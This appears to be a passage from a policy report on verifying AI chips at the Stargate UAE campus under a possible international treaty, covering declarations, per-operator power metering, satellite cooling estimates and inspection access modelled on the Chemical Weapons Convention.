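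American chips that G42 owns and runs would create a similar problem. China might ask to include them because they came from the United States, while the American government might answer that they belonged to a third country. The UAE could volunteer a count, as Kohl volunteered a promise, but China would have no treaty right to check it. The chips in G42's halls could be as powerful as those in the American halls next door, so a US–China treaty that ignored them would have a serious gap.

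A better solution could be for an AI treaty to forbid its members to send advanced chips to any country that had not agreed in writing to declare them. Similarly, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to stop trading one category of listed chemicals with nonmembers three years after the convention took effect. The UAE could still refuse, but it would lose access to the American chips that the campus needs. This would work less well if a supplier outside the treaty could sell the UAE chips of similar quality.

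The treaty would also need a fallback for existing halls. The host state could make the main declaration if it had accepted the duty to declare, and the home state would report separately on the halls its companies ran. If the host state had not accepted that duty, the home state's report would be the only one. The treaty body should then mark the host state's total as incomplete, because it would omit halls run by local companies.

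### What each government can demand from companies now

The United States already has some power to obtain data through its export controls. According to the Federal Register, exporters must keep records of shipments made under licenses and license exceptions, and exports under one exception that the July 2026 rule opened to approved recipients in the UAE require electronic filings. BIS, the US export control agency, also has an export control officer in the UAE. The US government imposed separate reporting requirements for G42's 35,000 approved chips.

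These powers are better for tracking deliveries than for describing what is running in a hall. An export record may show that Oracle received 10,000 chips in March, but not that it moved 2,000 of them to another hall in June. The government may also learn less in advance under the July rule, since BIS expects about 50 fewer license applications a year.

The United States has no general rule that would make OpenAI or Oracle report every large cluster they run abroad. A rule that BIS proposed in 2024 would have covered foreign branches of American companies, but it apparently never took effect. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), none of the three main proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI (the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act) had become law as of December 4, 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government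 block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also place evaluators inside AI companies, and they might learn where a model was trained. But the government would still have to separately require companies to report their chips if it wanted a complete list of American-run data halls in the UAE.

The UAE's main advantage is that the buildings are on its territory. It could require a chip count before granting a building permit, a business license or a connection to the grid. The security rules its ambassador described in 2025 are for Emirati organizations and may not apply to a hall that Oracle runs. G42's voluntary tracking system could supply useful data on American chips, but G42 could presumably stop sharing the data.

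The UAE would therefore probably need a new law, or a clause in each operator's contract, before it could promise full declarations of the American halls. The clause would have to cover any company that later took over the servers, or a sublease could end the duty to report. The United States would need a matching rule for American operators and their foreign subsidiaries. Without one, Oracle might refuse to give the Emirati government records that its Abu Dhabi subsidiary did not hold.

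## Would shared power and cooling defeat separate declarations?

Shared power and cooling would defeat separate declarations if inspectors had only the site's total electricity use or satellite images of its cooling equipment, because neither shows how much power each company's chips use. Trusted meters on each operator's servers would show this, and inspectors could then check the operators' figures against the site total. It would still be hard to work out the number of chips from their power use and to find meters that every state in the treaty trusts.

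### From the substation to the chip and out again

Electricity for a large data center arrives on high-voltage lines at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Cables called feeders carry it to each building. Inside, it usually passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries keep the servers running until backup generators start. Distribution equipment then sends it to the racks.

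The chips turn almost all of this electricity into heat. In a liquid-cooled hall, a coolant carries most of the heat from the chips to a separate water loop, which runs to chillers or cooling towers outside. The chillers, pumps and fans also need electricity, usually from the same substation.

The table shows what a meter would record at each point on a site where two companies run halls side by side.

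| Position of the meter | What it records | Does it isolate one operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Substation | All power entering from the grid | No |
| Feeder to a building | Servers, plus the building's own losses, lighting and cooling | Yes, if only one operator uses the building |
| UPS output to a hall | Servers and network equipment | Yes |
| Supply to a shared cooling plant | Chillers, pumps and fans | No |
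| Chilled-water pipes to a hall | Heat leaving the hall in the water | Yes, except for heat that leaves in the air |

The UPS output is the best place to measure an operator's share. A meter there excludes the losses in the UPS and counts the power whether it came from the grid, a battery or a diesel generator. Any racks that bypass the UPS would need their own meter.

The water pipes provide a second, independent measurement. The heat leaving a hall equals the flow of water multiplied by its rise in temperature and by water's heat capacity, about 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree Celsius. If the water warms by 10 degrees, removing 150 MW takes about 3.6 cubic meters of water per second. An error of 0.2 degrees in the temperature rise would change the result by 2 percent, or 3 MW. This measurement is fairly rough, but an operator who wanted to hide servers would have to falsify the water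 readings as well as the electricity readings.

### What is public about the campus's power

The campus will run on nuclear, solar and gas power, according to the official announcements. Two power plants under construction in Abu Dhabi are meant to serve data centers, but their developers haven't named the campus as a customer.

One is the 1 GW Al Dhafra gas plant. TAQA, a utility company, and EWEC, the emirate's only electricity supplier, announced in a joint statement published by Zawya that the plant would power "data centre projects." TAQA will own and run the plant, and EWEC will buy the electricity under a 24-year contract. TAQA's transmission company will connect the new supply to new customers. The plant should start operating by May 2027, according to Enerdata's *Ansaldo Energia will provide gas turbines for a 1 GW project*. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE are due before then, so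 they will need another source, presumably the existing grid.

The other is a solar plant that the state-run developer Masdar is building with EWEC. It combines 5.2 GW of panels with 19 GWh of batteries and should supply a steady 1 GW from 2027. PV Tech's *Masdar hits financial close on 5.2GW/19GWh ‘round-the-clock’ solar-plus-storage project* says the electricity is expected to go to AI data centers, but that nobody has announced a formal supply agreement. Modern Power Systems reports that the plant will serve "a local data centre" and the grid under a 30-year contract with EWEC. Both accounts could be right if EWEC buys the electricity and has not yet signed a contract with the data center.

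The two plants may not add up to 2 GW of steady supply. Five months before the campus was unveiled, MEED's *Abu Dhabi moves ahead with AI power plants* (2024) cited an industry source who said the gas plant was designed as backup for the solar plant. If that is still the plan, the two together might guarantee little more than 1 GW. Stargate UAE alone could need more than that, because Epoch AI projects that Stargate's computing equipment will need 1 GW before cooling and losses.

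It is unclear whether any generators will be on the campus. Data centers in Abu Dhabi can buy from the grid or get a "self-supply" license to generate their own power, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026). Aigazine, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that Stargate UAE will have four Ansaldo gas turbines on site, which would produce about 1 GW in the desert heat. Enerdata lists four Ansaldo turbines of the same model for the Al Dhafra plant, so these are probably the same machines. The plant may be on or beside the campus, or Aigazine may have confused a grid power station with a private one. EWEC's contract to buy the plant's electricity makes a grid connection more likely.

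The turbines' location matters for a declaration because turbines inside the site could power the halls without their electricity passing through the grid meter. This would not be unusual for a Stargate project, since at least three of the seven American sites will use their own gas plants, according to Epoch AI. The announcements identify no reactor or dedicated line for nuclear power, so it would presumably arrive through the grid, mixed with electricity from other sources.

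### What is public about its cooling

Epoch AI lists the cooling at Stargate UAE as "unknown." In TechNode Global's *G42 Provides Update on Construction of Stargate UAE AI Infrastructure Cluster* (2025), G42 reported that Khazna was finalizing the mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems and that the first mechanical equipment had reached the site, but it did not describe the equipment.

Liquid cooling is a reasonable guess for the campus. TradeArabia's *Khazna gets key certification for region's first AI liquid cooling data centre* (2026) reports that Khazna's 100 MW data center in Ajman, which Epoch AI uses as a comparison for the campus, has liquid cooling. At least six of the seven American Stargate sites will use closed-loop liquid cooling that does not evaporate water. ASHRAE, a professional association of heating and cooling engineers, describes direct-to-chip liquid cooling as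 the industry standard for AI.

For a treaty, it matters more whether the halls will share a cooling plant. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which also involves OpenAI and Oracle, a satellite image in Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows cooling units around the individual buildings, and substations in one corner of the site. If Khazna copied that layout, the operators in Abu Dhabi would share a substation but few chillers. Inspectors could then assign most of the overhead to particular buildings, because cooling uses 60 to 80 percent of the electricity that doesn't go to computing equipment, according to a rule of thumb from SemiAnalysis. The campus may therefore be easier to handle than the example of a fully shared cooling plant.

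### What a power reading reveals about chips

A power reading puts an upper limit on the number of chips that can be running. To calculate that limit, inspectors need to know how much power each chip uses. The research firm TrendForce estimates that a system with 72 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, the type planned for Stargate UAE, draws about 140 kilowatts, or 1.94 kW per chip (IT Business Net, *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country*, 2026). Epoch AI adds 14 percent to AI server power for the other computing equipment in a data center, which would bring the figure to about 2.2 kW. A round figure of 2 kW falls between the two and fits the announced plan of about 100,000 chips in the first 200 MW.

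A hall that draws 150 MW can run at most 75,000 chips at full power if each uses 2 kW. The operator could run 100,000 on the same power by limiting each to 1.5 kW, which would slow them down. Power draw therefore sets a more reliable limit on total computing power than on the number of chips, although even the total could be somewhat higher if the slower chips ran more efficiently.

A treaty would also have to settle what counts as one chip. Nvidia sells "superchips" that each contain two AI processors, so a server with 72 processors holds 36 superchips. Epoch AI warns that industry sources often mix up the two. An operator that declared superchips would appear to use about 4 kW per chip, and an inspector who assumed 2 kW would conclude that half the chips were missing from its declaration.

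Power use reveals much less about what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably difficult to classify chips' work from measurements such as power use if a state is trying to hide a violation. They are more hopeful if inspectors have temporary access to the code, because inspectors could then learn what measurements known jobs produce.

Fast power readings might show that a hall described as a storage facility was full of AI chips. Large training runs make a data center's demand jump and fall within milliseconds, as thousands of chips switch together between heavy calculation and exchanging data. SemiAnalysis cites a Google chart in which an AI data center's load fluctuates by about 15 MW, compared with 1.5 MW for an ordinary cloud data center. But these swings would not reveal which model the chips were training, and an operator could hide them with batteries or meaningless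 calculations. Hourly averages, which are enough to estimate chip numbers, would smooth them out completely.

### A 1,000 MW site with one meter

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the standard measure of a data center's power overhead. It equals the facility's total power divided by its IT load, the power used by servers and network equipment. A facility that draws 120 MW to run a 100 MW IT load has a PUE of 1.2.

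Companies usually publish PUE as an average over a period such as a year. Peak PUE tends to be slightly higher because cooling takes more electricity on hot days, which matters in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies unless it has better evidence. Reported averages vary more widely. Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025, while the Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports an average of 1.44 for data centers of at least 30 MW.

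Take an invented site that draws 1,000 MW. If inspectors know only that total and assume a PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, the IT load lies between these two figures:

- 1,000 ÷ 1.4 = 714 MW
- 1,000 ÷ 1.2 = 833 MW

The difference is 119 MW, enough to run about 60,000 chips at 2 kW each. A hall of the size used in earlier examples could run on that much power. Even if inspectors knew the PUE exactly, they would learn only the combined IT load, not whether an American operator had 300,000 chips and an Emirati one 75,000, or the other way round.

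A treaty should therefore require declarations to give more than the site's PUE and total power. PUE is also easy to misread because fans inside a server normally count as IT load, while pumps and fans in the building count as overhead. SemiAnalysis points out that replacing air-cooled servers with liquid-cooled ones can raise a site's PUE even as its total power use falls. If an operator moved pumps into its racks, its IT load would rise even if it added no chips.

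### The same site with a meter for each operator

Now suppose that the site has meters on each operator's servers and on the shared utilities. Operator A's servers draw 600 MW and operator B's draw 150 MW. Shared cooling, other services and electrical losses take the remaining 250 MW. The energy balance is:

site power = A's IT load + B's IT load + shared utilities and losses

1,000 MW = 600 MW + 150 MW + 250 MW

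The PUE is 1,000 ÷ 750, or 1.33, but nobody needs it to work out B's share.

In this example, the measurements have assumed standard errors of 0.5 percent for the site total, 1 percent for each IT load and 3 percent for the utilities. These percentages are illustrative and are not specifications of any meters at the campus. About two-thirds of readings should fall within one standard error of the true value. The utilities have the largest percentage because they include losses in transformers, cables and UPS units, which are spread over the site and hard to measure directly.

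| Quantity | Reading | Assumed error | Error in MW | Error in chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site total | 1,000 MW | 0.5% | 5 | 2,500 |
| Operator A | 600 MW | 1% | 6 | 3,000 |
| Operator B | 150 MW | 1% | 1.5 | 750 |
| Shared utilities and losses | 250 MW | 3% | 7.5 | 3,750 |
| Whole balance | 0 MW left over | | 10.9 | 5,500 |

Independent errors partly cancel, so the error in the balance is the square root of the sum of their squares: √(5² + 6² + 1.5² + 7.5²) = 10.9 MW.

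If B had no meter, inspectors could still estimate its load by subtracting A's load and the utilities from the total. That estimate would be uncertain by 10.8 MW, or about 5,400 chips. For a company with 75,000 chips, this is an error of 7 percent, compared with 1 percent using B's own meter.

Better meters would reduce the uncertainty, especially on the utilities, which contribute nearly half of the squared error in this example. If the utilities' metering error fell from 3 to 1 percent, the balance would be uncertain by 8.3 MW, or about 4,200 chips. If every reading had an error of 0.2 percent, the uncertainty would be 2.4 MW, or about 1,200 chips. If all the errors were twice as large as assumed, it would be 22 MW, or about 11,000 chips. B's meter would then be uncertain by 1,500 chips, still far less than the 60,000-chip gap from a single site meter.

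Converting power into a chip count adds much more uncertainty than the electricity meter does. B's 150 MW could run about 77,000 chips at 1.94 kW each or about 68,000 at 2.2 kW, a range of roughly 9,000 chips, compared with 750 from the meter. Inspectors could narrow this range by measuring a few racks of each type under full load instead of relying on a general estimate of power per chip.

### What the balance would catch

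If someone connected a secret hall with 20,000 chips to the substation and bypassed all the operators' meters, the site total would exceed the sum of the other readings by the 40 MW the hall draws. That is almost four times the balance's standard error and would be very hard to explain as chance. A secret room with 5,000 chips would draw only 10 MW, which is less than one standard error, so the balance alone wouldn't reveal it.

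The balance would also miss chips connected behind the utilities meter, which covers the cooling plant. If the 20,000 secret chips were in a room beside the chillers, that meter would read 290 MW and the figures would still add up. To catch this, inspectors would have to know how much power the cooling plant should use for 750 MW of servers at that day's temperature. Chips are easier to hide when more equipment shares the meter, so separate meters for the chillers, pumps and offices would help inspectors find them.

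If A helped B run extra chips on A's supply, the balance would again add up. But A's load would be too high for the chips A had declared, so inspectors might still notice. An excess of 10 MW would be hard to see in a load of 600 MW, but fairly clear if A had to meter each hall separately.

The balance would also miss an error that affected all the meters equally. If one contractor calibrated every meter against the same faulty instrument and they all read 1 percent too low, the site total would be 990 MW and the other readings would add up to the same figure, even though A's reading was 6 MW too low. Measuring for longer wouldn't help, because the error would be the same every month.

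If inspectors made a single balance for all 5 GW of the campus, with the same percentage errors, it would be uncertain by about 55 MW, and the secret hall with 20,000 chips would be too small to detect. Five separate balances of 1 GW each would reveal it. A treaty should therefore require a balance for each substation, which would be easier if a redesign put later phases elsewhere.

Sharing also makes it harder for one company to under-report its power use. At an isolated site, a single company might supply every reading, so it could adjust the total and the parts to match. On a shared site, if A reported 560 MW instead of 600 MW, the missing 40 MW would have to appear in B's reading or the developer's. B would be unlikely to accept a bill for A's electricity, and if the developer counted it as cooling, the cooling plant would look unusually inefficient. The check is weaker if the companies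 work together. Khazna and any G42 operator belong to the same group, so the American operators' readings would be more independent than theirs.

### Estimating capacity from satellite images

A state without access to the meters could try to estimate the capacity from overhead images. Epoch AI has published one of the most detailed methods for doing this. Its researchers identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units, and estimate how much heat each can remove from features such as the number and diameter of its fans, using a relationship they derived from the specifications of hundreds of products. They then divide the total cooling capacity by a factor that allows for heat from other equipment to estimate the IT load.

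These estimates can be very accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure. In other cases where they had a reference value, the estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of it.

These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy slightly, because Epoch AI adjusted its model using the same reference data. Epoch AI more cautiously estimates that an IT load calculated this way will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true load 80 percent of the time. In principle, the same equipment could have twice or half the predicted cooling capacity, depending on how the operator runs it.

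Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI's model for cooling towers gave a capacity of 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of its size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers.

Other evidence can narrow the range. For the Abilene site, Epoch AI compared six sources, including company statements, cooling equipment and chip numbers. Estimates from these sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. In the United States, many such sources are public permits, but Epoch AI notes that the availability of these documents varies widely around the world.

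SemiAnalysis used a similar approach at xAI's Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, Tennessee. By August 2025 it had counted 119 air-cooled chillers, which it estimated could provide about 200 MW of cooling, enough for roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The count shows how many chips the equipment could support, not how many xAI had installed. The Federation of American Scientists used Epoch AI's data in its study of satellite images, so its results don't independently confirm Epoch AI's accuracy.

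The table applies the methods to operator B, which has 75,000 chips in the invented example. It assumes that each chip uses exactly 2 kW.

| Evidence | What it would show about B's chips |
|---|---|
| Site total and a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 | Nothing about B alone; a range of 357,000 to 417,000 for A and B together |
| Satellite image of a cooling plant shared with A | Nothing about B alone |
| Satellite image of cooling units that serve only B | About 54,000 to 105,000, in four cases out of five |
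| Site total minus A's load and the utilities | 75,000, with a standard error of 5,400 |
| B's own meter | 75,000, with a standard error of 750 |

Satellite images could therefore reveal a large undeclared hall but could not verify one operator's share of a common cooling plant. They also miss some kinds of building, such as Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. As of early December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

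For Stargate UAE, nobody could yet apply the cooling method to Epoch AI's newest high-resolution image with much confidence, because it shows unfinished buildings.

### Idle chips, newer chips and backup generators

A power meter cannot detect chips that are switched off, so an operator could keep 20,000 undeclared chips in boxes and install them after the inspectors left. The meter would show the extra 40 MW only once the chips were running. Inspectors would need serial numbers and a physical count to find them earlier.

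Newer chips create the opposite problem, because they provide more computing power for each megawatt. If B replaced all its chips with a newer type and still drew 150 MW, its meter would show no change. The declaration's list of chip types would reveal the increase, but only if the state kept the list up to date.

Backup generators could make the site total misleading. If the developer ran 100 MW of diesel generators during a test, the grid meter would read 900 MW while the site still used 1,000 MW. The left side of the balance should therefore be:

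site power = grid imports + on-site generation + battery discharge − exports − battery charging

The same applies to any gas turbines on the campus. Each generator would need its own meter, and all the readings would have to cover the same hour. Otherwise an ordinary change in demand could look like a hidden hall. A hidden hall that ran entirely on its own generators would not appear in the balance, but it would need regular fuel deliveries and produce exhaust heat.

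Counting the generators is a poor substitute for metering them. Epoch AI finds that a data center's backup generators can often support its full peak load, but that some sites, especially the largest AI data centers, have much less backup. The war may instead lead to more backup power in Abu Dhabi, depending on the redesign, so many generators there could mean either more chips or just more caution.

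### Meters owned by the developer

Khazna would probably own many of the meters because it is constructing the buildings and their electrical systems. This is a problem because Khazna belongs to G42, which may also run some of the servers. The grid readings would come from other companies, but one of them is EWEC, which MEED describes as a state utility. An American or Chinese official might not consider any of these readings independent of the Emirati government.

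The simplest remedy is to install two meters at each important point, one owned by Khazna and one by the operator. Suppose Khazna's meter shows 150 MW for B's hall and B's own meter shows 143 MW. If both have a standard error of 1 percent, they would typically differ by about 2 MW, so a difference of 7 MW would justify an inspection. The meters should have different suppliers and calibrators, or they might share the same error. If G42 also ran the hall, both meters would belong to the same group of companies. Their agreement would then be weak evidence, and the treaty body would need to own one of them.

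Readings from the servers' own software are convenient but easier to falsify. In *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) warn that someone with physical access to a chip could easily make its software report the wrong location. The same person could presumably make it report the wrong power use. A sealed meter on the cable is better because it doesn't depend on the operator's software.

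Even sealed meters are not quite ready for a treaty between rival powers. Baker and colleagues propose power meters and other sensors as one way to check that a data center's declared work accounts for all its computing. Operators could add the sensors to existing data centers, but engineers still have to build or select suitable ones, make the enclosures tamper-proof and learn to predict how much power a given job should use. A treaty that only counted chips could start sooner, because it would not have to check what the chips are doing and so would not need those predictions.

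### Who should declare the shared plant

As host state, the UAE should declare the substation, the cooling plant and any on-site generators in an entry separate from those for the operators' halls. Khazna could supply the data for whatever it runs, and TAQA or EWEC could supply the data for the grid connection. The entry should list the capacity of each installation, the halls it serves and the position of every meter. It should also show where spare cables end, because a hidden hall would most likely draw its power from them.

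The operators should declare their own IT loads and refer to the UAE's entry for the shared power and cooling. If each operator also declared the shared power and cooling, as the American reading of the chemical rules would suggest, the 250 MW in the example would appear twice and the site would seem to use 1,250 MW. A second report from the United States on an American operator's hall should also leave out the shared power and cooling, because the American government would have little independent information about them.

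Separate declarations don't require dividing the 250 MW between the operators. A split in proportion to IT load would give A 200 MW and B 50 MW, but this would understate B's share if its older, air-cooled servers needed more cooling per megawatt than A's. The operators may need a formula like this for their bills. A treaty that limited the total power of each company's halls would need one too, and every company would argue for the formula that favored it. A treaty that set its limits in chips or IT load would avoid this dispute.

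## Who would admit inspectors, and to which parts of the campus?

If an AI treaty followed the Chemical Weapons Convention, the UAE would have to admit inspectors to every commercial hall on the Abu Dhabi campus, including those run by American companies. The government couldn't do this alone, because Khazna would probably control the gates and plant rooms, and each operator would control its own halls. End users might also have to release data about their work.

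### From the border to the server rack

Each step of an inspection depends on a different party:

| Step | Whose consent inspectors need | Likely reason for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the UAE | The UAE, and any state they cross on the way | An inspector's nationality; war |
| Gates and cooling plant | Khazna | Physical security |
| Substation | Khazna, or the utility that runs the grid connection | Protection of the power supply |
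| Data hall | The operator | Trade secrets |
| Inside of a server | The operator, and possibly the owner of the chips | Damage and lost computing time |
| Chip-hours used by each customer | The operator | Customers' confidentiality |
| Code and data behind a job | The end user | Trade or state secrets |

Part II of the convention's annex sets the rules for admitting inspectors to a country. Each state receives a list of proposed inspectors and has 30 days to reject any of them. It gives the others visas valid for at least two years. It can still object to an inspector later, but it can't remove anyone from a team after the treaty body has announced a visit. When the team lands, the state must let it in immediately and help it reach the site within 12 hours.

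The inspectors' instruments have to cross the border too. The state may check them on arrival, but it can't turn away equipment that the treaty body has approved. Export controls could restrict American instruments. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July 2026 rule, lists the license exceptions that the rule opened to the UAE, including one for international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI treaty would probably need a similar exception.

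The UAE already lets American customs officers conduct inspections and enforce US laws at a facility in Abu Dhabi, according to the UAE Embassy. But the US is a close partner, and its officers there check travelers, not Emirati data centers.

At the campus, OpenAI and Oracle, the private companies announced as operators of Stargate UAE, would have to open its halls to inspectors. Their staff would also have to run any test on the servers, because the annex forbids inspectors to operate a facility. A chip count would require nothing from the end users. If inspectors also wanted to check how the chips were used, the operator could list chip-hours under customer codes, without names or data. Only rerunning a job would require the end user's program code. If the end user refused to provide it, the treaty body could treat those chip-hours as unaccounted for.

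The UAE would owe the other treaty members access even if a company refused, so it would need the power to overrule the company. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 turns the Chemical Weapons Convention into domestic law and gives the energy department, DESNZ, the powers to carry it out. The UAE would need a law or contract clauses for its declarations, and these could also give inspectors a right of entry.

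### What the chemical treaty means by a host state

Under paragraph 8 of Part I of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a state is a "Host State" only if "facilities or areas of another State" on its territory are subject to inspection. Oracle is a company, so an Oracle hall would not make the UAE a Host State. Under paragraph 12, the UAE would instead be the "inspected State Party," because the inspection would take place on its territory.

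The inspected state's officials may accompany the inspectors, watch everything they do, object to questions put to staff, and receive copies of the data collected. At an Oracle hall, only the UAE would have these rights. The American government would probably object to that arrangement, since the secrets at risk would belong to American companies.

At a server room that the US Air Force owned and ran at Al Dhafra Air Base, by contrast, the United States would be the inspected state and the UAE the Host State, if both countries had joined the treaty. Under paragraphs 9 and 34 of Part II, both governments would have a say over the inspectors and receive notice of the visit at the same time. Paragraph 19 would make the United States responsible for the inspection itself. The UAE would have to "facilitate the inspection" and give the team the support it needed to work on time.

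An AI treaty could also give the United States a limited role in American-run commercial halls. The annex lets the inspected state choose the escorts, so the UAE could invite an American official to join them. A right for the home state to watch visits would protect trade secrets with little downside, but a right to block them would be much worse because inspectors would then need permission from two governments for every American hall.

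### Managed access in a data hall

Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. The annex sets it out in Part X, paragraphs 38 to 51, among the rules for challenge inspections, which one member requests because it suspects another of cheating. Inspectors can expect to enter most declared facilities about 27 hours after landing, allowing up to 24 hours to reach the perimeter and up to three for a briefing. At an undeclared place, the state can negotiate over the boundary and has up to 108 hours to give access.

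The inspected state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict some areas to individual inspectors. It can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing all of them. It must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has covered or closed off has nothing to do with the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The state may protect its national security but may not use this right to conceal a violation.

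An AI treaty could not copy these rules word for word. The annex lets a state cover "computer or electronic systems", among other things, which makes sense in a chemical plant, where the computers are incidental, but not in a data hall, where they are what the inspectors come to see. The treaty would have to let the operator hide screens, customer names and cable labels, but not the number of chips in a rack or their serial numbers.

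Random selection would transfer well to the campus. For example, a hall with 60,000 chips, 72 to a rack, has 834 racks. Suppose that 42 of them, about 5 percent, contain undeclared chips. Inspectors who opened 60 racks at random would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of the 42, and the operator could keep the other 774 racks closed. If only eight racks contained undeclared chips, the chance would fall to 45 percent, so a single visit would often miss small violations.

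No member had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, more than two decades after the convention took effect. Its managed access rules were carefully negotiated, but they have no record of working in a real dispute.

### A building with two operators

Suppose G42 runs the west half of a building and an American company runs the east half. The freight entrance is on the east side, and one plant room cools both halves. Inspectors arrive to check G42's chips.

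Under the annex, an inspection covers only the area defined in the inspectors' mandate or in a facility agreement (a standing agreement between the state and the treaty body about one facility). If the mandate names only the west half, the inspectors have no clear right to walk through the east half, but the UAE would still have to get them to G42's racks. A facility agreement could solve this in advance by setting a route along which the American company would cover its equipment and escort the inspectors.

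The plant room is harder to inspect because it serves both companies. If the inspectors read only the meters for G42's half, they couldn't tell whether a hidden cable from the plant room fed more of G42's chips. To rule that out, they would need every reading in the room, which would reveal how much power the American company uses.

G42's security design might make it a little easier to admit inspectors. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that the computing portion of the company's data centers is physically separate from all other systems, including the cooling and the cameras. If the campus has the same design, inspectors could attach instruments to the cooling system without creating a path into anyone's servers.

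### One inspection or several

Separate inspections give a dishonest operator time to move equipment. Suppose an operator declares 60,000 chips in each of two halls, but the second holds 70,000. Before inspectors count the second hall, the operator moves 10,000 chips, or about 139 racks, to a storeroom beside the first. It returns them to the second hall before the inspectors reach the first, so the inspectors count 60,000 chips in each hall.

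Serial numbers would not expose this trick, because the inspectors would never see the extra chips. Serial numbers would expose the opposite trick, in which an operator secretly sends 10,000 declared chips abroad and shows inspectors another 10,000 twice, once in each hall. Counting both halls on the same day would defeat either trick. Same-day counts matter most for halls that belong to one company or group, because two rival companies would have to conspire to move chips between their halls.

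Inspecting five halls together takes roughly as much labor as inspecting them separately. If each hall needs eight inspectors for three days, the total is 120 inspector-days. A single inspection requires 40 inspectors at once, which a small treaty body might not have. Separate inspections require only eight at a time, but they involve five journeys and five briefings, and the inspectors may have to check the same plant room five times.

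Separate inspections would protect secrets better. A team that walked through the whole campus would learn the layout of every company's halls and could compare them. This would worry the operators, who compete with one another, and officials concerned about attacks.

A combined inspection would keep most of the advantages of both. All the teams would arrive on the same day, but each would enter only one company's halls and write its own report. A separate team would check the substation and plant rooms. The treaty body would combine the totals, and no operator would see another's figures. If the treaty body had too few inspectors, it could close the exits of all the halls and choose at random which halls to count.

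The convention's rules on exits would need changes. During a challenge inspection, inspectors may log traffic and check vehicles leaving the site, but they may not check people or their personal cars. That loophole matters more for computing hardware, because a few AI chips could leave in the trunk of a car. The full campus would also have a boundary of about 20 kilometers if its 26 square kilometers formed a square, so it would be easier to watch the doors of each hall.

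### What G42 has built, and what it has promised

G42 already monitors its data centers, and it has promised to let American officials see some of the results. The two systems involved are at different stages:

| | Regulated Technology Environment | Common Operating Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keeps unauthorized people and companies away from controlled chips | Shows American partners where the chips are and who uses them |
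| Status | Operating by March 2026 | A pilot, with no public account of a finished system |
| Legal basis | Helped G42 meet US license conditions; unclear for chips shipped without a license | Voluntary |
| Coverage | G42 data centers with controlled American chips, and some cloud services for government clients | American chips that G42 owns and uses |

G42 says the controls in its Regulated Technology Environment include restricted access, staff screening, continuous logging and system separation. According to Semafor, G42's data centers do not employ Chinese nationals, and their sensors can detect changes in computing levels that might mean a customer is building a very large model. The US State Department called the environment "already operational" after a March meeting with Emirati officials, according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting*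 (2026).

It is less clear which halls the environment covers. AI Infra Summit's *Alex Trafton*, a conference biography of Core42's security chief, describes it as a program for AI data centers with export-controlled American chips. Circuit's *Core42 walks tightrope between AI growth and global regulation* says Core42 also uses it as a "sovereign wrapper" around Microsoft's cloud services for government clients. Neither description implies that the environment would apply to a hall that OpenAI and Oracle ran for themselves. It might apply to the chips in such a hall if G42 owned them, since G42 promised in November 2025 to use the environment to govern the chips it had just been allowed to buy.

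The Common Operating Picture is at an earlier stage, and accounts of it differ. In February 2026 G42 announced its "intent to develop" the system, and in March the State Department said that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" it. A later UAE Embassy page describes a pilot that already tracks every token (a small unit of text that a language model processes), but G42 had written only that it intended to deploy such tracking. The embassy may be describing progress since then, but it does not say how many chips or sites are involved, so its page is weak evidence that the full system exists.

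Combs reports in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state, told Congress the system could give American policymakers "total transparency" about G42's clusters. The July 2026 export rule in the Federal Register mentions neither of G42's systems. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that the rule removed the security conditions attached to earlier licenses and left the US government with less visibility. That argument is convincing for new shipments, which no longer need a license. But G42's current approval runs only until April 2027, which gives the company a strong reason to keep cooperating until then.

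### Why a report to Washington is not evidence for Beijing

If the United States, China and the UAE all joined an AI treaty, American officials could look at the Common Operating Picture and conclude that G42 was obeying the rules, but they would be relying on a system built and run by G42. Chinese officials would have only the Americans' word for it, and the campus is a joint project with American companies.

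The system also has a different purpose from a treaty inspection. G42 announced it as a way to show that only authorized users reach American chips. An authorized customer could carry out a training run that the treaty banned, and the system might record nothing unusual. The system would not cover chips from other countries, or American chips that G42 neither owned nor used.

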